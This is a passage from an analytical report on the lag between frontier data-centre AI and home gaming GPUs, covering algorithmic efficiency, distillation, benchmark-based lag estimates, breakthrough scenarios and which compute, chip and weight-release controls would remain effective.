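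The 20-fold figure makes home training look worse than it is, because it applies to a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, which an RTX 5090 does in two minutes. In the extrapolation, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by 63% for every 4.1-fold increase in computation. At that rate, a run of 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a year's work for the card, would have a total gain of about 1,900-fold, more than half the gain at the 2023 budget. The gain for a frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be nearly 40 times that of the year-long run at home, though this takes the extrapolation much further.

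The estimate already extrapolates far beyond the experiments, whose largest transformer had 29 million parameters. Tadepalli uses an older total from the same research, 6,930-fold, which is about twice the current one. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that LSTMs might scale better with more tuning, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers. The two innovations still supplied most of the gain when they raised or lowered the difference in scaling by 25%, so the general finding is more reliable than the exact number.

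All these gains are relative to the LSTM, which language model developers abandoned long ago, and home users have transformers too. A mixture-of-experts model needs about half as much compute as an ordinary transformer, and Gundlach and colleagues assume that this saving is the same at any size. The data centres' advantage would widen further only if somebody found another method whose benefit grows with the size of the training run.

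Such a method would be hard to discover on a gaming card, because in a small run it might look no better than existing methods, or worse. A researcher without a data centre would then have no reason to keep working on it. If Byrnes's brain-like algorithm behaved this way, small groups would be much less likely to find it than he expects.

Better training text may have the opposite effect. Patel and Han got their 12-fold saving in runs that a gaming card could do, and they think careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for poor text. A large model can train on mediocre text without much harm, and strict filtering would leave its developers with too little data. Home users can download the same filtered collections as everyone else. But most of these collections come from the same crawl of the web, which limits how much more anyone can gain from filtering.

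Scale dependence matters much less to someone who only runs models, because the gains depend on the size of the training run, not on the machine that runs the model. Training a 27-billion-parameter model takes 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have been a large run in 2023, and anyone who downloads the model gets the full benefit of methods that work best at that scale.

### What data centres put into small models

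Small models also improve because companies train them on more data than their size would seem to justify. According to DeepMind's Chinchilla study, training on about 20 tokens per parameter takes the least computation to reach a given loss. For a model with 27 billion parameters that would be 540 billion tokens, so one trained on 15 trillion gets 28 times as many. By the same rule, the company could have used the same 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a better model, with about 140 billion parameters, on 2.8 trillion tokens. But that model would take up 70 GB at 4 bits and need five times as much computation per token to run.

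The companies do this mainly to save on inference. Patel and Han write that frontier models get up to 100 times as much training as they would under the Chinchilla rule, partly to make them cheaper to run. Tadepalli cites a 2023 estimate that cutting inference computation tenfold, through longer training or distillation, takes 10 to 100 times as much training computation.

In distillation, a small model learns to reproduce the output of a larger "teacher" model, either its worked answers or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. This gives the small model more to learn from than raw web text, which shows only the one word somebody wrote at each point. Alibaba distilled Qwen3-30B-A3B from larger Qwen3 models, which helps to explain how it beat a 72-billion-parameter model with a tenth of the training computation, not counting the computation used to train the teachers.

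None of these estimates isolates distillation's share, but a rough calculation shows how much remains to be explained. The optimal training computation rises with the square of a model's size, so methods that reduce it 3-fold a year let models shrink by the square root of 3, or about 1.7-fold. Under the densing law, models shrink 11-fold a year. The remaining sixfold reduction, about three quarters of the yearly halvings in size, must come from something else. Longer training and distillation are the obvious candidates, though better reinforcement learning and tuning to the tests probably account for some of it.

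There is some evidence that distillation matters less than this suggests. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate of algorithmic progress, and including them gave a similar result. But companies often don't say which of their models are distilled, so the main estimate probably included some anyway. The estimate was also for training computation, whereas distillation may do more to reduce model size.

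Home users therefore share in the gains mostly through released models that others paid a great deal to make. If the releases stopped, home users could still train models on text generated by existing ones, but slowly. Even if a gaming card could run a 27-billion-parameter teacher model at the card's full arithmetic speed, about 3,900 tokens per second, it would generate only 120 billion tokens in a year. That is enough to teach an existing model new skills, but less than a hundredth of the 15 trillion tokens used to train one from scratch.

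## How far behind the frontier home computers are today

Home users' lag is the time between the frontier reaching an ability and consumer hardware reaching it. Because home users depend on released models, this lag can be measured from release dates, by taking the best model that fits on a gaming card and checking how much earlier a frontier model first scored as well on the same test.

### Epoch AI's estimate from August 2025

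Epoch AI did this with four measures. It counted only models that fit entirely in the graphics card's memory at about 4 bits per parameter, leaving room for about 2 GB of overhead and the working record of an 8,000-token conversation. By that rule, the RTX 4090 could hold up to 28 billion parameters and the RTX 5090 up to 40 billion.

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the best scores of frontier models over time and another to those of home-sized models. The lag is the average number of months between the lines. For example, on 15 July 2025 LG released EXAONE 4.0 32B, which scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% on 5 December 2024, a little over seven months earlier.

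| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Many tests combined | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice exam questions | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

The three shorter lags partly measure the same thing, because the Intelligence Index then included the other two tests. Epoch AI also warned that developers of small open-weight models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result gives this some support, since users there ask their own questions and developers can't prepare for a fixed list. But home-sized models were catching up there too, gaining 125 points a year while the frontier gained 80.

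### The same comparison in late 2026

The strongest candidate for a 32 GB card is now Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, released in August. It works on a 24 GB card and runs comfortably on a 32 GB one, according to *Qwen3.8-27B requirements* (Popular AI, 2026). Artificial Analysis gives it 20 points on the current Intelligence Index, well above the median of 11 for comparable models. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini, a small open-weight model released in November, only matched that score (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

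The current index dates from October, so the version in use in August is a better guide to when the frontier passed a given level. On that version, Qwen3.8 27B was one point behind GLM 5.2, which had matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). GPT-5.4 came out on 5 March, 162 days (5.3 months) before Qwen3.8 27B. Since Qwen3.8 27B is a point below GLM 5.2, its true match may be a slightly earlier model, so five to six months is a fair estimate of the lag.

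Other measures give longer lags, though the available scores are for Alibaba's older Qwen3.5 models, from 25 February 2026. Design for Online's *Qwen* lists Qwen3.5 27B at 84.2% on GPQA Diamond, close to the 84% that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored eleven months earlier, on 25 March 2025. The Qwen score seems to be for the model with reasoning turned off, so its best score may be a few points higher. If it could match the 87% that Grok 4 reached in July 2025, the lag would be under eight months.

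The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI gives 144.9 to a hosted version of Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that takes up 17.5 GB at 4 bits. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini passed that level on 16 April 2025, ten months before the Qwen model's release. The Qwen score's uncertainty range is 141 to 151, so the lag could be several months shorter or longer.

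The lag for that generation was shorter on the Intelligence Index too. HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence* reports that Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the version in use in April, the same as GPT-5 at its medium setting. GPT-5 came out 6.6 months before Qwen3.5 27B.

| Measure | Home-sized model | Score | Frontier model with about the same score | Lag at release |
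|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, August version | Qwen3.8 27B, 14 August 2026 | 52 | GPT-5.4, 5 March 2026 | 5.3 months |
| Intelligence Index, April version | Qwen3.5 27B, 25 February 2026 | 42 | GPT-5 (medium), 7 August 2025 | 6.6 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Qwen3.5 27B, 25 February 2026 | 84.2% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | 11.1 months |
| ECI | Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, 25 February 2026 | 144.9 | o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 | 10.4 months |

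These lags are measured from the day the home-sized model came out, and they grow until a better one replaces it. No model that fits on the card seems to have clearly beaten Qwen3.8 27B since August, so on the Intelligence Index, home users in early December are still where the frontier was in early March, nine months earlier. In February, Alibaba's home-sized models were nearly four months further behind on ECI than on the Intelligence Index, and the same difference today would make the lag about 13 months. Based on test scores, a reasonable estimate for December 2026 is therefore nine months to a little over a year, not much different from 2025.

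A home user who stays nine months behind the frontier is now further behind in ability than before, though, because the best models are improving faster. The best ECI score rose from 147 with o3 in April 2025 to 158 with GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, about one point a month. Bogaart and colleagues report that it then reached 174 with Claude Fable 5.2 in November, a rise of about two points a month. Epoch AI recalculates the index as results come in, so scores from different months are only roughly comparable, but the difference in pace is large.

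### Open-weight models too big for a gaming card

Many estimates of the lag of "open models" are shorter because they include models of any size. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months on ECI since January. For each day, it found the last date on which the frontier was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average rose to six months if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the model it was catching up with. The average gap was 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months.

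The lag between open-weight models and the frontier has varied. It was nearly ten months on the Intelligence Index when DeepSeek V3 came out in December 2024, and 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, by yaroslavvb's count. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

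The lag also depends on the task. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares Z.ai's GLM 5.3 with earlier closed models and finds that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning from photographs about IKEA furniture assembly.

Most of these models don't fit on a gaming card. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, has 1.7 trillion parameters, according to Willison. But the limit is looser than Epoch AI's 2025 rule if the PC's ordinary memory counts too. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) describes a test in which a 748-billion-parameter DeepSeek model ran on a PC with one RTX 4090 by also using ordinary memory. In October, a version of that model tied for the highest score among released open-weight models on the new Intelligence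 Index, with 32 points. If that setup counts as a home computer, the best home score rises from 20 to 32, but the model, like GLM 5.2, needs far more memory than most home PCs have.

Running a model this way is also slow. Bartlett (2026), in *Nineteen gigabytes of my 3090 sat empty. The 3060 kept up*, ran Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model Frieder had used for puzzles, on a PC with 32 GB of ordinary memory. The PC had to fetch some of the parameters from its solid-state drive for every token and produced 8.7 tokens per second.

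### Why private tests show a longer lag

Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones on tests whose questions their developers haven't seen. A 2026 comparison on 17 benchmarks measured how long an open-weight model took to reach each score threshold after a closed model first did. The recent lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

The most likely explanation is that developers prepare for public tests. The questions may get into the training data, or a developer may repeatedly adjust a model and keep the changes that raise its score. Companies with closed models can do this too, but Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers may do it more aggressively. The large developers of closed models also have more business customers, who show them where their models fail at real work.

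Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its index in October so that tests with private questions or answers made up 60% of it. The gap between open-weight models and the leader widened from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters Moonshot had not yet released, scored 46. The best models already available to download scored 32, below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 at 36. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a new set of research tasks, it scored 34%, while the leader scored 63%.

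Keeping the questions private can't explain all of the longer lag, because the new tests also cover different and harder work. Some of the longer lag may be measurement error. To keep questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, where faults in the setup can slightly reduce a model's performance. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which could make the closed models look better than they are.

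The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has its own test tasks, also found a gap. It concluded that GLM 5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when it came out, though it was still well below the strongest closed American models, including Claude Opus 4.8. In an earlier CAISI evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 63% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out more than two months after Claude Opus 4.6 and a day after GPT-5.5.

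All these comparisons are for open-weight models of any size. Nobody seems to have measured the difference between public and private tests for home-sized models, though Epoch AI's warning about tuning was specifically about those models. If private tests add four months to their lag too, home computers are at least 13 months behind.

Public tests also become too easy. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its index in September because the best models were scoring close to the maximum. Frontier models have little room to improve on such a test, so a small model appears to catch up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that each benchmark suits a particular era and that one fixed set should not be used to judge models from every period.

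### Long tasks, speed and memory for long texts

The lag is longer on long tasks. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM 5.2 performed about as well on narrow cybersecurity tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February 2026. On longer exercises it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of seven months. Earlier open-weight models had trailed by 6 to 10 months, so the gap had narrowed. METR found a similar lag for Kimi K2. Its time horizon was just under an hour, about the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older.

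A model can also match an old frontier score but take too long to be useful. On the servers that Artificial Analysis tested, Qwen3.8 27B took 28.8 minutes per task at 64 tokens per second, which is about 110,000 tokens. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) reports that a Corsair mini PC costing about $4,000 ran the model at 19.8 tokens per second. At that speed, the same task would take about an hour and a half. An RTX 5090 at its ceiling of 133 tokens per second would need about 14 minutes, perhaps less, because Qwen3.8 can predict several tokens at a time.

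Long texts are less of a problem than they used to be, because newer models need much less memory for them. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that some reasoning models already wrote 20,000 tokens per answer, which would increase the working record from 6.6 to 15 GB. By its formula, that would leave room on an RTX 5090 for about 25 billion parameters instead of 40 billion. In *A 74B model at 128K, on one used 3090*, Bartlett (2026) ran NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, which has 74 billion parameters, on a 24 GB card that also had room for 128,000 tokens of text. The model produced about 90 tokens per second, slowing to 82 with 100,000 tokens of text. Unless some of the model was in the PC's ordinary memory, its parameters must have taken up less than three bits each.

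### Models that companies have not released

Every lag here starts at a frontier model's public release. If the company had already been using the model internally for months, counting from then would make the lag longer. Epoch AI says its four-month figure may be too low partly because leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons.

For example, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but didn't release it until 16 April 2025. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B was ten months behind o3 on ECI counting from the release, and 14 months behind counting from the announcement. The released version may have differed from the announced one, so the extra four months are an upper estimate for this case. The delay could be longer for other models, and outsiders often have no announcement to count from.

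Someone choosing a model to use should count from the public date, but a government that wants to know how long a dangerous ability takes to reach home computers should count from the internal date, when the ability first existed. The government would then have more time than if it counted from the public date, but only if the company told it about the model.

### Copying a model and training one

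Companies trained all of these home-sized models in data centres, so the lag depends on how quickly somebody releases a comparable model and makes it small enough to run at home, not on how fast a gaming card can train. On the Intelligence Index, GLM 5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. About two months later, Qwen3.8 27B, which fits on a gaming card, came within a point of GLM 5.2. The first delay depends on how fast a rival catches up and whether it gives its model away, and the second depends on methods such as distillation.

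Home-trained models would be much further behind. Epoch AI estimates that training Yi 6B, which the Chinese company 01.AI released in November 2023, took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, equivalent to 50 years of computing on an RTX 5090. If training methods have become 2.5 times more efficient each year since then, the card would now need about three years to produce the same result. A model trained from scratch on one card throughout 2026 would therefore probably be weaker than Yi 6B, which scores 104 on ECI. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126. This suggests a lag of well over three years, and the meek-models formula gives eight or nine.

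## How long the delay would be after a breakthrough

A better learning algorithm would bring home-trained models closer to the frontier of today, and a simple formula gives a rough idea of how much closer. The formula is this report's own. Let R be a frontier developer's advantage, meaning how many times more effective compute it puts into a training run than a home machine can supply in a year. Let G be the factor by which the home machine's effective compute grows each year. Home training then reaches today's frontier after this many years:

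wait = ln R ÷ ln G

If R is 300,000 and G is 4, the wait is about nine years, because nine fourfold increases in a row come to 262,000.

Now suppose somebody publishes an algorithm that makes everyone's training K times more efficient. To match today's frontier, the home machine has to make up only the part of R that K doesn't cover:

wait after the breakthrough = ln(R ÷ K) ÷ ln G

If K is 1,000, a home user could match today's frontier models in about four years instead of nine. But the frontier developer has the algorithm too, and can soon train a model with 1,000 times the effective compute of its last one. R is still 300,000, so a home user would need nine years to match the new model, the same lag as before the breakthrough.

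### What the measured values imply

Those were round numbers, and for a frontier run and a year's work on an RTX 5090, R is closer to 100,000. After a breakthrough, a developer could raise R sharply by using more of its hardware for one run. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. If the whole site were used for one run for a year, R would be about 7 million.

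G combines better hardware with better methods. The top gaming card tripled in speed in a little over four years, or about 1.28-fold a year. For methods, Tadepalli pools several estimates into 2.5-fold a year. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds only 1.6-fold when data and model size stay fixed. Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses 10-fold once all stages of training count, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The highest estimate is the 60-fold catch-up rate in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on AI risk. With R at 100,000, the formula gives these results:

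| Yearly gain from better methods | G | Wait for today's frontier | Wait after a 1,000-fold breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*) | 2.0 | 16 years | 6.4 years |
| 2.5-fold (Tadepalli) | 3.2 | 9.9 years | 4.0 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 12.8 | 4.5 years | 1.8 years |
| 60-fold (MIRI) | 77 | 2.7 years | 1.1 years |

The delay depends much more on G than on R. At a G of 3.2, raising R from 100,000 to 7 million adds less than four years. The 60-fold rate is probably too optimistic for home training, because it may include gains from distillation, for which a gaming card is too slow. A delay of two to four years with a breakthrough, or five to ten without one, seems more likely.

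Someone with more hardware would have a shorter wait. Byrnes thinks researchers might use ten H100s, which are as fast as 47 gaming cards. At a G of 3.2, that would cut the four-year wait after a breakthrough to about eight months.

Slower progress in consumer hardware would lengthen the delay modestly. If gaming cards stopped improving, G would fall from 3.2 to 2.5 and the wait would grow from four years to five. The rise in the RTX 5090's price from $2,000 to $5,000 adds about nine months for someone on a fixed budget. More shortages are possible, since memory makers earn more from AI companies than from consumers. *‘AI hardware’ directory* lists a 2025 announcement by Micron, a large manufacturer, that it was leaving the consumer memory business to concentrate on memory for AI.

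### A fixed ability and a moving frontier

The computation used in frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, compared with 1.28-fold for the top gaming card. If both trends continue, R will grow nearly fourfold a year, and home users would wait 14 months longer to match each year's frontier model than they did for the previous year's. Growth in single runs may have slowed, however, and if R stopped growing, the wait would stay at about ten years.

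The gap can also be measured by how long ago the frontier was where home training is now. If a frontier developer's raw computation grows fivefold a year and its methods improve 2.5-fold, its effective compute grows about 12.5-fold a year and takes 4.6 years to grow by a factor of 100,000. A model trained at home today would therefore match a frontier model from about four and a half years ago. Home training won't match today's frontier for ten years, which is longer because home machines improve much more slowly than the frontier has.

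A 1,000-fold breakthrough would immediately raise home training to the level of frontier models less than two years old. It would also give frontier developers as much improvement as they normally get in 2.7 years. The relevant measure for someone worried about a particular dangerous ability is therefore how long home models would take to reach it. The distance from the frontier matters more when a home model has to compete with the best one available, for example in finding flaws in software.

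### If companies release the trained models

Most home users would download a model instead of training one, so the delay would be the time a rival needs to reproduce the breakthrough and release a model, plus the time somebody needs to make that model fit into 32 GB.

Reasoning models are the best recent precedent. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes them as an improvement as big as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. OpenAI released a preview of its o1 model in September 2024, and by the end of January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released an open-weight rival, R1. In July 2025, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, which fits on a gaming graphics card, nearly matched o1 on PhD-level science questions. This major change of method therefore reached home computers ten months after the first preview, about as long as ordinary improvements take.

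Cloutier and colleagues find that in each era, one company first jumps ahead with a new method, and then the others work out what it did and catch up. Open-weight models have taken half as long to match the first closed model in each new era as in the one before. The delay can't keep halving indefinitely, because rivals need time to train and test a model, but the trend gives no reason to expect a longer delay next time.

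Rivals also catch up faster than the formula predicts. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Under the formula, a company with a tenth of the leader's computation should trail by about 11 months if its computation grows at the frontier's rate. Yet Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. Distillation and copied ideas probably explain much of the difference, though tuning for public tests may explain some.

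A brain-like model might be much harder to shrink. If it needed 100,000 GB, as one byte per synapse implies, fitting it onto one card would take 3.4 years at the densing law's rate of 11-fold a year. It would take about 15 years at the rate of 1.7-fold a year that better training methods alone would give. The faster rate comes from models that no longer have to learn. If a brain-like model needs its spare capacity to keep learning on the job, the slower rate may be more accurate, and downloading the model wouldn't help a home user much.

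### If the algorithm is public but people have to train their own

The delay before home training could reach human level depends on how much computation the new method needs. The table shows how long it would be until one gaming card could finish the training within a year, for three possible amounts of computation. The largest is 1,000 times a human lifetime's computation, which the critical commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* thinks early versions of the method might need. The last column shows how long the same run would take if it could use all of Colossus 2 at 40% of full speed.

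| Computation needed for human level | Wait if G is 3.2 | Wait if G is 12.8 | Training time on Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²² FLOP (Byrnes) | 1.8 years | 10 months | about half a minute |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (one lifetime, middle estimate) | 5.1 years | 2.3 years | 28 minutes |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (an early, inefficient version) | 11 years | 5 years | 20 days |

Even on Byrnes's estimate, the wait is close to zero only if every step of the training can use 4-bit numbers.

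The commenter expects a gap of "more than a year" between a big cluster automating much of AI research and a gaming GPU training a superintelligence, which looks like a cautious minimum. If the first success takes 10²⁷ FLOP, the wait is at least five years at either rate, and about three even at MIRI's 60-fold rate. Superintelligence would presumably take longer than human-level AI. The commenter expects the whole transition to last between six months and a few years, with some chance of a decade. The shorter end of that range would require methods to improve much faster than they have so far, which could happen if AI systems did the research.

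Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the steady efficiency gains of language models come partly from their reliance on huge amounts of data and computation, so a brain-like AI wouldn't get those gains. If the brain's method also arrived nearly complete, as he expects, only better hardware would raise G. Gaming cards would then take about eight years, instead of 1.8, to become fast enough for his own estimate at 16 bits. The one-GPU view therefore depends on the method being efficient enough from the start. If it fell even tenfold short, home users would have to wait for slow improvements in gaming cards or for the gradual software progress that Byrnes doubts.

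The new algorithm might also help large training runs more than small ones. In Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues' extrapolation for the transformer, the efficiency gain is nearly 40 times as large for a frontier run as for a year-long home run. If the new algorithm behaved the same way, R would rise from 100,000 to about 4 million, and home users would need 13 years instead of ten to match the new frontier. Their wait for today's abilities would depend only on how much the algorithm helped home-scale runs.

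### If more computation stops helping

Home users could stay level with the frontier only if ability stopped rising with computation somewhere within a home machine's reach. The data centre's extra computation would then buy it no extra ability, and R would no longer matter. If ability levelled off at a higher point, the wait would depend on the distance to that point:

wait = ln(computation at the ceiling ÷ what a home machine can do in a year) ÷ ln G

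If computation beyond a human lifetime's worth added nothing, home users would catch up with data centres in about five years at a G of 3.2 and then stay level. Pilz and colleagues point out that some useful tasks do have ceilings like this, but home users would catch up overall only if abilities in general had one.

Byrnes doesn't believe that. He expects plenty of room above human level, from bigger networks, faster thinking, and copies that merge what they have learned. The commenter agrees, and guesses that around the level of top human experts, each tenfold increase in computation will add about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability. If so, a developer with 100,000 times the computation would be about six standard deviations ahead, roughly the distance between an average person and the best in a billion. The guess is very rough and may not hold over so wide a range, but it would have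 to be far off for the lead to disappear.

### Secrets and stolen models

Secrecy adds to the delay for people who download models, because no other company can release a similar model until it learns the algorithm. It may not delay home training. If home machines would need four years of improvement to reach an ability even with the new algorithm, a leak after three years would not delay them, because they would keep improving while the algorithm was secret. This assumes that improvements made in the meantime also work with the new algorithm. Better hardware would, but refinements to language models might not.

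So far, secrets have tended to last for months. Pilz and colleagues write that efficiency gains now spread mainly through employees who change companies, and one person could easily take a simple algorithm with them. But some advantages seem to last longer. Mertens and colleagues found that small developers needed 61 times as much computation as Microsoft, the most efficient developer in their data, to reach the same performance, but only 2.3 times as much as DeepSeek. At a G of 3.2, a home user would need three and a half years to make up a factor of 61, and nine months to make up a factor of 2.3. Microsoft's lead may reflect its training data and teacher models as much as its algorithms. Efficiency also varied 41-fold among models from the same developer, so some of what looks like secret knowledge may be luck or specialisation.

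A stolen model would spread faster than a stolen algorithm, since it needs no training. But a frontier model wouldn't fit on a gaming card, so the thief would need a server to run it and much more computation to distil it into a version small enough for home use. A state or a rival company could do that easily. If the thieves then posted the files online, the delay for home users would be only the time needed to shrink the model.

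### When AI does the research

Frontier companies will be the first to have large numbers of AI systems that can do capable research, which could make the companies' own training more efficient. Suppose these systems give one company five years of ordinary progress in methods within a single year. If ordinary progress improves efficiency 2.5-fold a year, the company gains an extra factor of 39. If it keeps the results secret, R rises to about 4 million, and home users need three more years to match its new model. If it publishes them, home users reach today's frontier three years sooner.

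Tadepalli estimates how likely AI research is to keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers. For that to happen, AI must take over more kinds of research task quickly enough, and each chip must do more research on the tasks AI has already taken over. For each condition, he calculates how many times the gain doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates only if both results are above 1. His central estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. Because the efficiency estimate is so close to 1, acceleration occurred in only 49% of his simulations.

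Other limits could slow the leaders down. Tadepalli leaves out the computation that AI researchers would need for experiments. Ho notes that if the largest efficiency gains appear only in big training runs, companies may be unable to find them without more computation. In a July 2026 Epoch AI report, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up the work and combining the results might hold back even millions of AI researchers.

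The rate of efficiency progress, which largely determines G, is also the biggest uncertainty in Tadepalli's forecast. Acceleration occurred in 85% of the fifth of his simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest. So if efficiency improves quickly, today's abilities will reach home computers sooner, but the leading companies are also more likely to extend their lead.

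## Which central controls would still work if little computation were needed

A government can lengthen the delay between data centres and consumer hardware only by controlling something it can find. It can make developers report or stop training runs that use more than a certain amount of computation. It can restrict exports of AI chips, register the large ones and inspect data centres. It can also ban companies from publishing a model's weights, or researchers from working on certain methods.

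Each of these measures depends on how people make AI. A compute threshold works only if dangerous models take more computation than harmless ones. Chip controls and inspections work only if training takes more chips than anyone can hide. A limit on releasing weights matters only to people who can't train an equally good model themselves. A limit on research works only if the people who might make the discovery are few enough to watch or persuade.

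The best-known threshold is in the EU's AI Act, which classes a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). One RTX 5090 would need about 3,800 years to do that much computation. The European Commission can also apply the same label to a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or impact, and it must change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

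Home computers today can run models not far behind the frontier, but they are about ten years from being able to train one. Home training might follow a breakthrough within two to four years. In Byrnes's scenario, people could train human-level AI at home almost as soon as somebody published the method.

| Measure | Home computers can only run frontier models | Home training follows some years later | Home training is possible at once |
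|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Covers every frontier run | Has to keep falling | Set too high, or impossible to enforce |
| Chip export controls and registers | Limit who can train | Work until gaming cards are enough | Miss gaming cards |
| Data-centre inspections | Cover all frontier training | Cover the first models | Cover only the largest developers |
| Limits on releasing weights | Add up to nine years | Add up to about three years | Add nothing |
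| Limits on research | Slow progress everywhere | Postpone home training | Help only before the discovery |

### A draft treaty with low limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has published a full draft treaty that combines most of these measures. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the US and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely, which might take decades.

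The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of what DeepSeek-V3 used. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to hand over its code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Anyone could do smaller runs without permission. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

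Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they propose limiting computation instead. They set the limits low because nobody knows how much computation is dangerous, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same amount.

The treaty would also require any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be kept at a declared site that inspectors can visit. Each country would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would then update the register every 90 days. Members would have to give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips, and would normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the treaty. Inspectors could use cameras and power readings to check that nobody was using the declared chips for banned training.

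Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A lower limit would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. The limit also fits the training thresholds, since 16 H100s using 8-bit numbers at half of full speed would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The table uses those assumptions for the H100s, and 16-bit numbers at 40% of full speed for the gaming card.

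| Limit or estimate | FLOP | One RTX 5090 | 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty: approval needed | 10²² | 3.8 years | 1 week |
| Byrnes's estimate for human-level AI | 2 × 10²² | 7.6 years | 15 days |
| Treaty: ban on further training of existing models | 10²³ | 38 years | 10 weeks |
| Treaty: ban on new training runs | 10²⁴ | 380 years | 2 years |
| EU: systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 3,800 years | 20 years |

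The chip limit also applies to memory, at 1,280 GB. A cluster of 40 RTX 5090s would reach that, although matching the arithmetic speed of 16 H100s would take about 75. An ordinary gaming PC is far below both limits.

### What stopping weight releases would gain

Home users get a frontier ability when somebody releases a model that fits on their card or when they can train one themselves, whichever happens sooner:

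delay = the shorter of (wait for a released model, wait for home training)

If nobody releases weights, only the wait for home training is left. With methods improving 2.5-fold a year, the delays are roughly as follows:

| Situation | Delay with releases | Delay without releases |
|---|---|---|
| Home computers can only run frontier models | 1 year | 10 years |
| A 1,000-fold breakthrough brings home training closer | 1 year | 4 years |
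| Home training is possible at once | none | none |

The ten-year and four-year delays are upper limits, because a single leaked or stolen model could end either one early. Withholding the model file achieves nothing if people can immediately train the model at home.

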